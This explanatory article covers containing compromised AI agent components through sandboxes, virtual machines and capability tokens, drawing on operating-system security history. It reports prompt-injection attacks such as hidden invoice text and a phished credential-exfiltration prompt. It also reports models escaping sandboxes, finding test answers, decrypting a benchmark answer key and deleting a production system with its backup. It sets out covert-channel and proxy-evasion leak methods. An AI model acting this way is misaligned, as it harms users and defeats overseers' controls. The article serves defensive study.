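# Isolated Sub-Agents and Capability Tokens: Containing a Compromised Part of an AI Agent System

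## Agents, sub-agents and what it means for one to be compromised

Isolated sub-agents and capability tokens are two ways to limit the damage one part of an AI agent system can do once it stops acting for its user. Isolation runs each part of the system in its own closed-off environment. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that specifies which actions its holder may take on which resources. Both ideas come from operating systems, where people have worked for decades on how far to trust a running program.

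### Agents and the work they delegate

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. As *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the loop, the model reads its context, which is the text it receives at that step: instructions, history and the results of earlier actions. It then proposes an action, other software carries the action out and adds the result to the context, and the model reads again. The proposal is a tool call, a request to run a named function with particular parameters, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The model only emits text, and another program carries out the request, so a check on that program holds even when the model has gone wrong. The order of the calls is decided as the loop runs and depends on the context, which often includes text from strangers.

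An agent can hand part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. Suppose a company's accounts department asks an orchestrator to deal with the week's supplier invoices. A reader sub-agent opens the attachments, which can come from anyone who knows the department's email address, and returns the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank account. A payment sub-agent receives that information and can move money.

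One agent could do all of this, and the usual reasons for splitting the work have little to do with security. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes two problems with a single long conversation: useful information gets buried under logs and intermediate output, and the model performs worse as less relevant material accumulates. Sub-agents can process that material in separate conversations and return summaries. They can also work in parallel, or divide a document of several million tokens into manageable pieces. This costs more, since every sub-agent does its own model and tool work. By March 2026 the pattern was common enough that the software developer Simon Willison called it "widely supported" and listed its documentation for several coding agents (Willison, 2026).

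Splitting work among agents can also improve security. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a sub-agent can read untrusted material and pass structured facts to its parent agent instead of the raw text. But in current products, dividing the work to keep a conversation tidy often doesn't divide the permissions.

### How a component comes to act against its user

A compromised component is a part of the system that no longer acts for the user, whatever the cause. Some causes involve no attack on the model.

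The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which text, usually in content an agent reads, makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to remove. The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by marking the input as data, which the database engine will never execute. A language model has no such marking to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a line hidden in a job applicant's CV telling the model to approve the candidate can have the same effect as an instruction from the recruiter.

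An attacker's instructions can be very cheap to deliver. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* describes a proof of concept in which the attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description field. The bank's assistant later read them as part of the customer's transaction data. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's device.

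Hostile instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address. Claude read and posted the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would miss this attack because the request came from the user.

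A malicious skill or plug-in enters the system when someone installs it. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a malicious skill that researchers presented as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. The model could not have noticed, because only a script's output enters its context, not the source code. In a criminal campaign that investigators disclosed in February 2026, twelve publisher accounts placed at least 1,184 malicious skills on one marketplace. Another malicious skill was installed more than 1.7 million times during July 2026 and stole login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies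 remained on machines where it was already installed.

An attacker who steals an agent's key can act in the agent's name without manipulating the model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual web standard for granting an application limited access to an account. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

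Finally, the model may misbehave without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach) to finish a task. They have also searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but in the company's experience they are also better at getting round restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives another example: an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

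### Why containment assumes a breach

The risk from any of these depends on how likely a compromise is and how much damage it does. Training, filters and careful prompts reduce the likelihood quite well. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since followed. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

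The larger number matters more for the accounts department, because an attacker can send a hundred invoices and choose when to stop. David C goes further and argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, so they should plan for the remaining risk. Asking a person to approve each action provides limited protection. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the requests mounted up.

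Containment therefore assumes that some component will fail and tries to limit the blast radius, the most damage a component could do with the access it has. Muruaga argues that an attacker can induce an agent to leak documents through outside email only if the agent has access to it, whatever text reaches the agent's context. David C's similar rule of thumb is to estimate the impact of an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools.

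*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a production system and then its backup. The second deletion required no new permission, because both systems accepted a credential that the agent already held. That credential determined how much damage the agent could do, and an instruction to leave the backup alone would not have changed what the agent could reach. A backup can't protect against an agent whose credential gives it access to both systems.

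Opinions differ on how far to trust such limits. Anthropic argues that going without capable agents is a growing disadvantage, so it makes sense to cap the possible damage and deploy them. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies also calls for limits on access, but it tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would presumably rule out paying invoices.

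The cautious position has some merit, because containment can't remove the danger in a permission that the task needs. Muruaga states explicitly that his scheme does not stop a compromised agent from making a bad choice within its authorised scope. For example, a payment sub-agent has to be able to pay. Limiting the amount and the permitted payees can make a wrong payment smaller and less useful to a thief, but some wrong payments will still be possible.

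### One attachment and one set of credentials

Suppose one of the week's attachments is hostile. It looks like an ordinary invoice, but it contains white text on the white page with a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The hidden text also includes instructions to pay every outstanding invoice into a new account and to send the supplier ledger to an outside address. The reader sub-agent takes this text into its context and follows the instructions.

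Suppose also that all three agents share one set of credentials, which covers email, the accounts system and the bank. The attacker then does not need to deceive the orchestrator or the payment sub-agent, because the reader can carry out the whole attack by itself.

This may hold even if the developers never gave the reader a payment tool. If the reader has a command line for unpacking and converting files, it can use that to find the shared key and call the bank's interface directly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found the conditions for this in the coding agents it examined. Those agents kept credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Every sub-agent, tool process and MCP server inherited the credentials, and any process running under the same user account could read them. In such a system, the reader and the payment agent differ mainly in their instructions.

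So the attacker gains access to the money, the ledger and anything else the credentials open, such as the mailbox. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that a compromised agent that extracts data with shared credentials looks just like a legitimate one, which makes the incident harder to investigate. The bank's records would show an authorised payment from the company's own system.

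The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The guidance classes this as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

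If the reader sub-agent has only a credential for opening attachments and cannot reach any others, an attacker can do much less with the same hostile text. The attacker can no longer make payments through the reader, but can still make it report a false bank account number to the orchestrator. That is a serious problem, but the theft now depends on another component accepting the false number.

### Separating execution, context and authority

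A developer who calls a sub-agent "isolated" may mean that its execution, its context or its authority is isolated. Isolating its execution limits where it runs, and so which files, processes and network addresses it can reach. Isolating its context limits which text its model receives and which of its output reaches other agents. Isolating its authority limits which calls its credentials permit on which resources.

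Products routinely provide one of these without the others, so a sub-agent that "has its own context" is not necessarily contained. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a summary. But it starts in the main conversation's working directory and inherits nearly all of that conversation's tools unless the developer restricts it. Giving it a separate copy of the code repository is optional. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* setup guide, Codex sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy and, unless the developer chooses otherwise, the parent's tool servers. A developer can also make an individual sub-agent read-only.

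*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that in the agents it studied, successive tool calls shared a single context, with no deliberate policy to separate them. Text that one tool brought in stayed in that context when the model decided how to use the next tool.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, present a formal model that separates context from authority. Each new sub-agent gets a memory setting, which determines whether it inherits all, some or none of its parent's memory, while its role determines which resources it may use. A system can therefore set a sub-agent's memory correctly and still give it access to the wrong resources. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, instead divide the subject by interface into five boundaries, including those between agent and tool and between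 one agent and another. They argue that failures as different as prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often begin with a loss of isolation at one of these boundaries. Their division is useful for finding where an attack entered, but the division into execution, context and authority shows more directly what the attacker can do next.

In the invoice system, neither protection alone stops the reader from paying the attacker. If only the context is separate, the orchestrator never sees the hostile page, but the reader can still make the payment with the shared key. If only the execution is separate, the reader runs in its own virtual machine and can't touch the company's files, but it can still make the payment if it has the shared key and a network route to the bank.

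Separate authority can also fail when used alone, although it seems the most important kind of separation because it takes the power to pay away from the reader. If the reader and the payment sub-agent run under the same user account on the same machine, the reader may be able to read the payment sub-agent's credential from a file or an environment variable. If the two share a context, the attacker's text reaches the payment sub-agent directly, and that agent can then make the fraudulent payment with a credential it is entitled to use.

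## Least privilege, capabilities and sandboxing in operating systems

In the 1960s many people began to use one computer at the same time, so the operating system, the program that starts and controls all the others, had to decide what each person's programs could access. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the main ideas in a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Testers had tried to break into many different general-purpose systems, and had always found a way to reach information they had no right to. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, the tutorial offered eight design principles that tend to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

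### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. The same paper gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make bookings, and can cancel one if the agent can supply the passenger's name. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold that permission from the reservation agent so that police requests for a list go to the right level of management.

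Least privilege mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also makes misuse of a permission easier to investigate, because investigators need to examine only the few programs that had it.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The argument for it is that people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. If an administrator forgets to list a legitimate user, that user complains and somebody corrects the list. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a forgotten rule leaves a file open to everyone, and this may go unnoticed because honest users never try to open it.

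Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A system runs faster if it remembers that a program has already passed a check, but this shortcut is suspect because the owner may have withdrawn permission since then. Unix, on which Linux is modelled, takes this shortcut when it checks permission as a program opens a file but not at each later read. A program that already has the file open can therefore usually keep reading it after the owner has changed the permissions.

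Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery between users as possible. Anything that several users' programs depend on can carry information from one to another, and a mistake in it can harm all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend putting a new function in a library that each user can replace, rather than in the shared core of the operating system, when either would work.

Two of the remaining principles also matter for containment. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use almost never exposes its flaws. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single deception is enough to open the box.

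Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". According to Smith, the 1975 list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had published a year earlier, drawn from experience with Multics, an early multi-user system.

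### One file under an access control list and under a capability

Least privilege requires a way to record who may do what. For example, Dana, a bookkeeper, is allowed to read and change a file called "ledger", while Imran, an auditor, is only allowed to read it.

An access control list is a list of authorised users that the operating system keeps with a file. When Imran's program asks to open the file "ledger" for reading, the operating system looks up whose program it is, finds Imran on the list and checks that his entry includes reading. The program supplies only the file's name, which anyone could type, so permission depends on who is running the program.

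Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object it names. When Imran's program presents a ticket for reading the ledger file, the operating system doesn't need to look up Imran. If Imran starts another program without giving it the ticket, that program can't open the file.

A capability system has to stop programs from forging capabilities. In Saltzer and Schroeder's illustration, every word of the computer's memory has an extra bit marking whether it contains a capability. Only special instructions can store a word with the bit on, and any ordinary write turns it off. A program can therefore copy a capability it holds, but it can't create a new one by writing the right numbers into memory.

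Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities, and each entry points to an object and states the permitted actions, such as reading without writing. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that isn't listed. A computation can also start a subordinate one with a separate list and grant it chosen entries, with the same permissions or fewer. Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one was later called attenuation. Dennis and Van Horn intended the arrangement for debugging, so that a programmer could run faulty code with access to only a few objects.

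Lists and capabilities can look like the same information filed differently. Suppose there is also a payroll file:

| | ledger | payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, write | read |
| Imran | read | no access |

An access control list is a column of this table, and a list of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that the table omits differences between the two systems that matter once programs are running. In a system of access control lists, the rows are nearly always people, because nobody could update every file's list each time a program starts or stops. Every program Imran runs therefore has all of Imran's permissions, so a game can read the ledger. A capability system can give each running program its own row.

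The game in this example has ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The game names the ledger, and the request succeeds because Imran started the game. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. This is convenient, but it causes problems when a program acts for two people at once.

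### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT in the same directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

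A user could also name a file in which the compiler should put debugging output. SYSX happened to contain another file, BILL, with the company's billing information. The loss then took four steps:

1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
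3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

The user had no permission to write to BILL, but nothing in the sequence tested the user's permission.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject output names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could reject only BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

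Tymshare instead added a system call that let the compiler declare whose permission it was using, its own or the user's. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of permission, and things other than files also needed protecting. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Applying least privilege more strictly would have only partly helped. If the compiler could have written only to STAT in SYSX, the billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics. The compiler needs permission to write to STAT, so the fault lies in using that permission to write output to a file the user named.

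In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only to write statistics. The user supplies a capability for the output file, which the compiler uses to write the debugging output. A user who has no capability for BILL can't direct the output there, even if they know the file's name. A capability combines designation (saying which file) with permission (being allowed to write to it), so the user can't name a file and rely on the compiler's permission to write to it.

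Miller and colleagues note that a badly written program can still be a confused deputy if it holds many capabilities and tries each in turn until one works. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for. They also distinguish capabilities that are references inside an operating system from ones that work more like keys or certificates. In SPKI, a standard for signed authorisation certificates, the certificate contains the resource's name as readable text, so someone can copy the name and send it without the permission. The recipient therefore has to keep track of which certificate came with which request.

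### How a program obtains a reference

The strictest version of the idea is the object-capability model. Everything in the system is an object, including files and running programs, and an object can act on another only by sending a message over a reference to it. The reference is the capability. A program can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

- It had the reference when the system started.
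- It created the object, which gave it the only reference to that object.
- Its creator passed on the reference when creating it, from those the creator held.
- Another program, holding references to both the program and the object, sent it the reference.

Suppose Imran's audit program has references to the ledger and to a printing program. It can send the printing program a reference to the ledger and a request to print it. If neither program has a reference to the email program, the ledger can't reach the email program by this route, however either program behaves.

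An examiner can therefore follow the references to work out a limit on what a program could ever reach, without reading its code. This holds only if the program can't reach anything except through references. Java, for example, lets ordinary code import a standard module for opening files by name, so code that has received no references may still be able to read the disk. Variants of Java such as Joe-E were designed to prevent this.

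### OpenSSH, Capsicum and web browsers

Few people have ever used a pure capability system, but parts of the idea are at work in very common software.

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a remote computer. Its server needs root privilege to start sessions for any user. On Unix, root privilege is permission to do almost anything. The server also has to process messages from strangers who haven't logged in. If one program does both jobs, a mistake in the message-handling code can give a stranger control of the machine.

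*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes privilege separation, which divides such a server into parts with different levels of privilege. A monitor process keeps root privilege. An unprivileged process handles the network and sends the monitor requests for the few operations that need root. OpenSSH's documentation explains that, until the user has logged in, the unprivileged process runs under a special account with an empty directory in place of the file system. An attacker who takes over the process at that stage gets access to that directory and a narrow channel to the monitor.

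The split prevented known vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after Provos and colleagues built it. This is good evidence for the approach, since they could not have designed it around flaws nobody had found. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory. A flaw in the monitor would still be as serious as before the split, which is a reason to keep it small.

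Capsicum, presented in 2010, brings capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. It builds on the file descriptor, the number that Unix returns when a program opens a file. Whether the program can open the file depends on the file's name and on who is running the program, but afterwards the program needs only the descriptor to use the file. Miller and colleagues describe Unix file descriptors as nearly equivalent to object capabilities.

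A process that enters Capsicum's capability mode can no longer open files by name. It can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that other processes send it, and each descriptor can carry limits, such as read-only access. A program that unpacks compressed files could open the compressed file and the destination, then enter capability mode before reading any of the data. If hostile data exploits a bug in the unpacking code, the attacker can write bad data to the destination but can't open the user's private keys.

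Hardy had warned against adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms. In his experience, such systems sometimes suffered from the drawbacks of both, and he thought capabilities had to be the foundation. His objection only partly applies to Capsicum, because capability mode turns off the traditional mechanism for any process that enters it. But programmers have to adapt each program to use capability mode, and programs they haven't adapted keep their ambient authority. CloudABI, which offered an environment built entirely on Capsicum's model, ended in 2020 for lack of interest.

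Web browsers, where any page can contain untrusted code, apply the idea on the largest scale. Chrome and other modern browsers run page content in restricted processes that have no direct access to the user's files, and a more privileged browser process acts for them. When a page requests a photo to upload, the browser process shows the user a list of files, and the page gets access only to the one the user picks. The user's choice both designates the file and grants permission, much as in Hardy's solution to the compiler problem.

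At first, one of Chrome's restricted processes could contain pages from several websites, so an attacker who took over the process might read data from all of them. In 2018, Chrome began putting different sites in separate processes by default on desktop computers. This makes it much harder for a page from a hostile site to get data from a bank's site open in another tab. The process that displays the bank's site still has the account details, because it needs them to display the site.

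### A program that can't write anywhere can still leak

A program with legitimate access to secret data can often pass it on without permission. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs a service written by someone else and has to give it confidential data. The customer has already denied the service access to everything else. The confinement problem is to stop the service from sending the confidential data to the service's owner. Lampson thought such a leak was worse in one respect than a service doing its job badly, because wrong results leave the customer with evidence and a leak generally doesn't.

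Some of Lampson's examples are easy to foresee. The service might save the data in its owner's directory, send a message to another program, or remember the data until the owner next calls it. Others use things that people wouldn't normally think of as a means of communication. The owner receives a copy of the bill, so the service can encode information in the amount. Or the service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine measures how the system slows down. Such a signal may be slow and noisy, but with a suitable code it will get through as long as there is any effect.

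A service can use file locks as a channel to leak data to its owner. Suppose the operating system prevents two programs from having the same file open if either is writing to it. The service needs only permission to read certain files that its owner can write to. It opens a file to send a 1 and leaves the file closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. Two more files, used the same way, signal that a bit is ready and that the other side has received it.

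Lampson sorts the routes by which a service can leak a customer's data into storage that the system maintains, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the service to call any other program, including the operating system, would be enough to confine it, but Lampson calls this rule impractical. The alternative is to confine every program the service calls, except those the customer trusts not to leak data. The customer must also determine what goes into the remaining channels, for example by working out the bill in advance from a published price list. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the service down or generate pointless disk activity. If that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how fast data leaks.

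Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel through which a program might leak data, even in a moderately complex system. Least privilege instead limits what a program can leak by withholding data it doesn't need.

### Revocation, confinement and reviewing access

Saltzer and Schroeder admired capabilities for their simplicity and flexibility, but they also described objections that people have raised ever since. In their example, Doe gives Smith a capability to read a file, then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Smith has stored the capability in some unknown place, so Doe can disable it only by destroying the file, which also cuts off everyone else who was using it. Smith may also have given copies to other people without telling Doe, and listing everyone who can now read the file would require searching the whole system for copies. With an access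 control list, Doe could revoke Smith's access by deleting Smith's name from the list.

Miller and colleagues reply that revocation is possible if Doe plans for it. Doe creates a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on to the file, and gives Smith a capability for the forwarder. Doe keeps a separate capability that can switch the forwarder off. Smith can use the forwarder as if it were the file, and can pass the capability to others. When Doe switches the forwarder off, Smith still has the capability, but neither it nor any copies can be used to reach the file. If Doe creates one forwarder for each recipient, Doe can cut off Smith without affecting the other recipients.

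The method dates from 1974, and Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of it themselves, so the claim that capabilities made revocation impossible was never quite true. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the supposed proofs of that claim to an analysis that considered only how access rights were arranged. That analysis left out the forwarder's behavior, which also limits access. Still, an owner who has handed out a direct capability can't add a forwarder afterwards.

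In the object-capability model, a program can send a capability only to a program it can already reach. The confinement objection, that whoever holds a capability can pass it to anyone, is therefore false for this model. But W. E. Boebert published a more technical argument in 1984. In his example, a program with high clearance may read public files but must not write to them, because it might copy secrets there. A program with low clearance stores its own capability for writing to a public file inside that file. The high-clearance program reads the file, picks up the capability and can now write secrets where anyone can see them.

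Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if permission to read data includes permission to read capabilities. Most capability systems separate the two, so the high-clearance program can read the text of the public file but can't take a capability from it. They concede that Boebert is right about any system that doesn't distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. This is a risk when capabilities are just strings of bits, which a program can copy into any message. Separating capabilities from data still controls only the spread of permissions. A program that can't pass on its capability for a file may still read the file and signal the contents through one of Lampson's covert channels.

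The reply is weaker on reviewing access. Following the references shows who could ever reach a file, but listing who can reach it now still requires a search. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that forwarders helped only slightly with this. They preferred to confine freely copyable capabilities to the system's lowest layer, with access control lists above them as the lasting record of who may do what.

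To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the file's access control list, whether O'Hara may change the list, and whether O'Hara may change who is allowed to change it.

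## Running sub-agents in separate sandboxes and virtual machines

A rule about who may open a file works only if programs can't access the file some other way. That is hard to guarantee for an agent with a command line, because it writes and runs new programs that nobody has reviewed. Isolating the agent therefore means putting a boundary around whatever code it runs.

### What the code still shares with its host

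The host is the machine that runs the isolated code. Its most sensitive part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to access these through the kernel. A program may be able to exploit a kernel bug with a carefully made system call and take over the whole machine.

Developers mostly choose among four kinds of boundary. The overhead ratings below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers.

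| Boundary | What the code inside has of its own | What it shares with the host | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A list of permitted files and domains | The kernel | Very low |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel | Low |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, through a few restricted calls | Medium to high |
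| Virtual machine | A complete kernel | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | High |

A process sandbox is an ordinary program running under extra rules. Anthropic's version uses existing tools, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and the rules also cover any program the sandboxed one starts. It blocks access to files and domains the rules don't allow, but the code inside still sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel. Developers can filter out the calls a program doesn't need, but some programs need calls so broad that a secure filter is difficult or impossible to write. gVisor's documentation describes code in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

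Code in a container can open only the host files shared with it, and can't see the host's other processes. The container's settings determine what else it blocks. The hardened example in Anthropic's guide has no network, can't change its own system files, and can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so runaway code can't exhaust the host. A kernel bug could still let the code escape the container.

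gVisor, an open-source project, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. When a program asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the call. For some requests, such as reading a host file, gVisor does have to call the host, but it makes its own call instead of passing on the program's. An attacker would need to exploit one bug in gVisor and another in the host's kernel, and the two have no code in common. Calculations run at about full speed. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

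Code that exploits a kernel bug in a virtual machine takes over only that machine's own kernel. To break out of the machine, it has to attack the hypervisor or the software that imitates disks and network cards. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, imitates only the devices they need and can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds.

The gVisor developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but their *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation makes a system safer, because the imitated devices can be more complicated than a system call and have bugs too. The developers have an interest in defending their own product, but Anthropic, which uses both gVisor and virtual machines, rates them equally strong when set up correctly.

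None of these boundaries stops code from misusing what it is allowed to access. If hostile text takes over the invoice reader inside a virtual machine, the attacker can still read every attachment in that machine. A separate kernel also gives little protection against hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's data from the other program's effects on their shared processor. Side channels are closely related to Lampson's covert channels.

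### File mounts and network routes

To give isolated code files to work on, a developer mounts a host directory so that it appears inside the sandbox. The invoice reader could have the week's attachments mounted read-only, plus a scratch directory in memory that disappears when the sandbox stops. If an agent has to edit files, an overlay can store its changes in a separate layer so that a person can inspect them before applying them to the originals.

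Read-only access can still expose secrets because project folders often contain passwords and keys in configuration files. Anthropic's guide therefore suggests copying in only the files the task needs. A link inside a permitted folder can also point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking the resulting path.

The strictest network setup gives the sandbox no connection except a channel to an outside proxy, which forwards requests to approved domains and refuses the rest. But because the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually read only the domain name that the program declares, and a program can sometimes declare an approved name while contacting a different host. Data can also leave through an approved domain, as Anthropic learned when files left one of its products through the company's own interface.

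Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, explains that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out any secret it can read. If only its network access is limited, it can escape the sandbox and regain that access, for example by changing a script that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) contains an unintended example of what an open network allows. Perot and Chen ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and asked one of them for a screenshot of a web page. The agent's chat interface couldn't display the screenshot, so the agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The screenshot showed gVisor's public website, so nothing leaked, but the same sandbox would have let the agent upload a supplier ledger.

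### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The designs differ mainly in what Claude needs to access and how well the typical user can judge what Claude is about to do.

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the design mostly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and customers from one another. It also limits how useful Claude can be, because Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

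Claude Code works on a developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved 93% of these requests. Most were presumably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted Claude more often while it worked. Interrupting depends on someone noticing that the agent has gone off course, which is harder when several agents are working at once.

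Anthropic then added a process sandbox. Commands inside it can read files and write within the project folder, but by default they can't make network connections. Claude needs permission only to go beyond those limits. In the company's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The remaining requests are more informative because each one concerns an action outside the sandbox's limits.

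The sandbox restricts commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the host. A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, a developer downloaded a repository to review it, and its settings file defined a hook containing an attacker's command. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

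Claude Cowork is for office work, and its users often can't tell what a shell command will do, so asking them to approve one gives little protection. Anthropic therefore has Claude work inside a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. Claude can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user has chosen and one that holds settings. The user can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A compromised Claude can still ruin the files in a writable folder.

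In all three products, the standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up. The file leak happened because a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Capable people have attacked the standard components for years, so Anthropic recommends distrusting whatever a developer builds around them. Isolation itself can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in what Willison called an "accidental cyberattack".

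### Why only file and network limits would have stopped the phished prompt

The phishing exercise of February 2026 is the clearest case for a fixed boundary. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Approval requests would have helped no more than a filter, because they would have gone to the same employee, who already believed a colleague needed the task done. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

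The attack needed to read a file in the user's home directory and then send its contents to an outside address. A file limit that hides the home directory stops the first step, a network limit stops the second, and neither requires working out what anyone intended.

Either limit alone would have stopped this prompt, but each could fail under slightly different conditions. The file limit would not have helped if the credentials had been in the project folder, where Claude has to read files, and the network limit would not have helped if the attacker had found a way to receive data through an approved domain. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, allows reading by default, so it relies on the network limit against the original prompt. It also asks the user about newly requested domains, and a user who trusts the email might well approve the attacker's domain.

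### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

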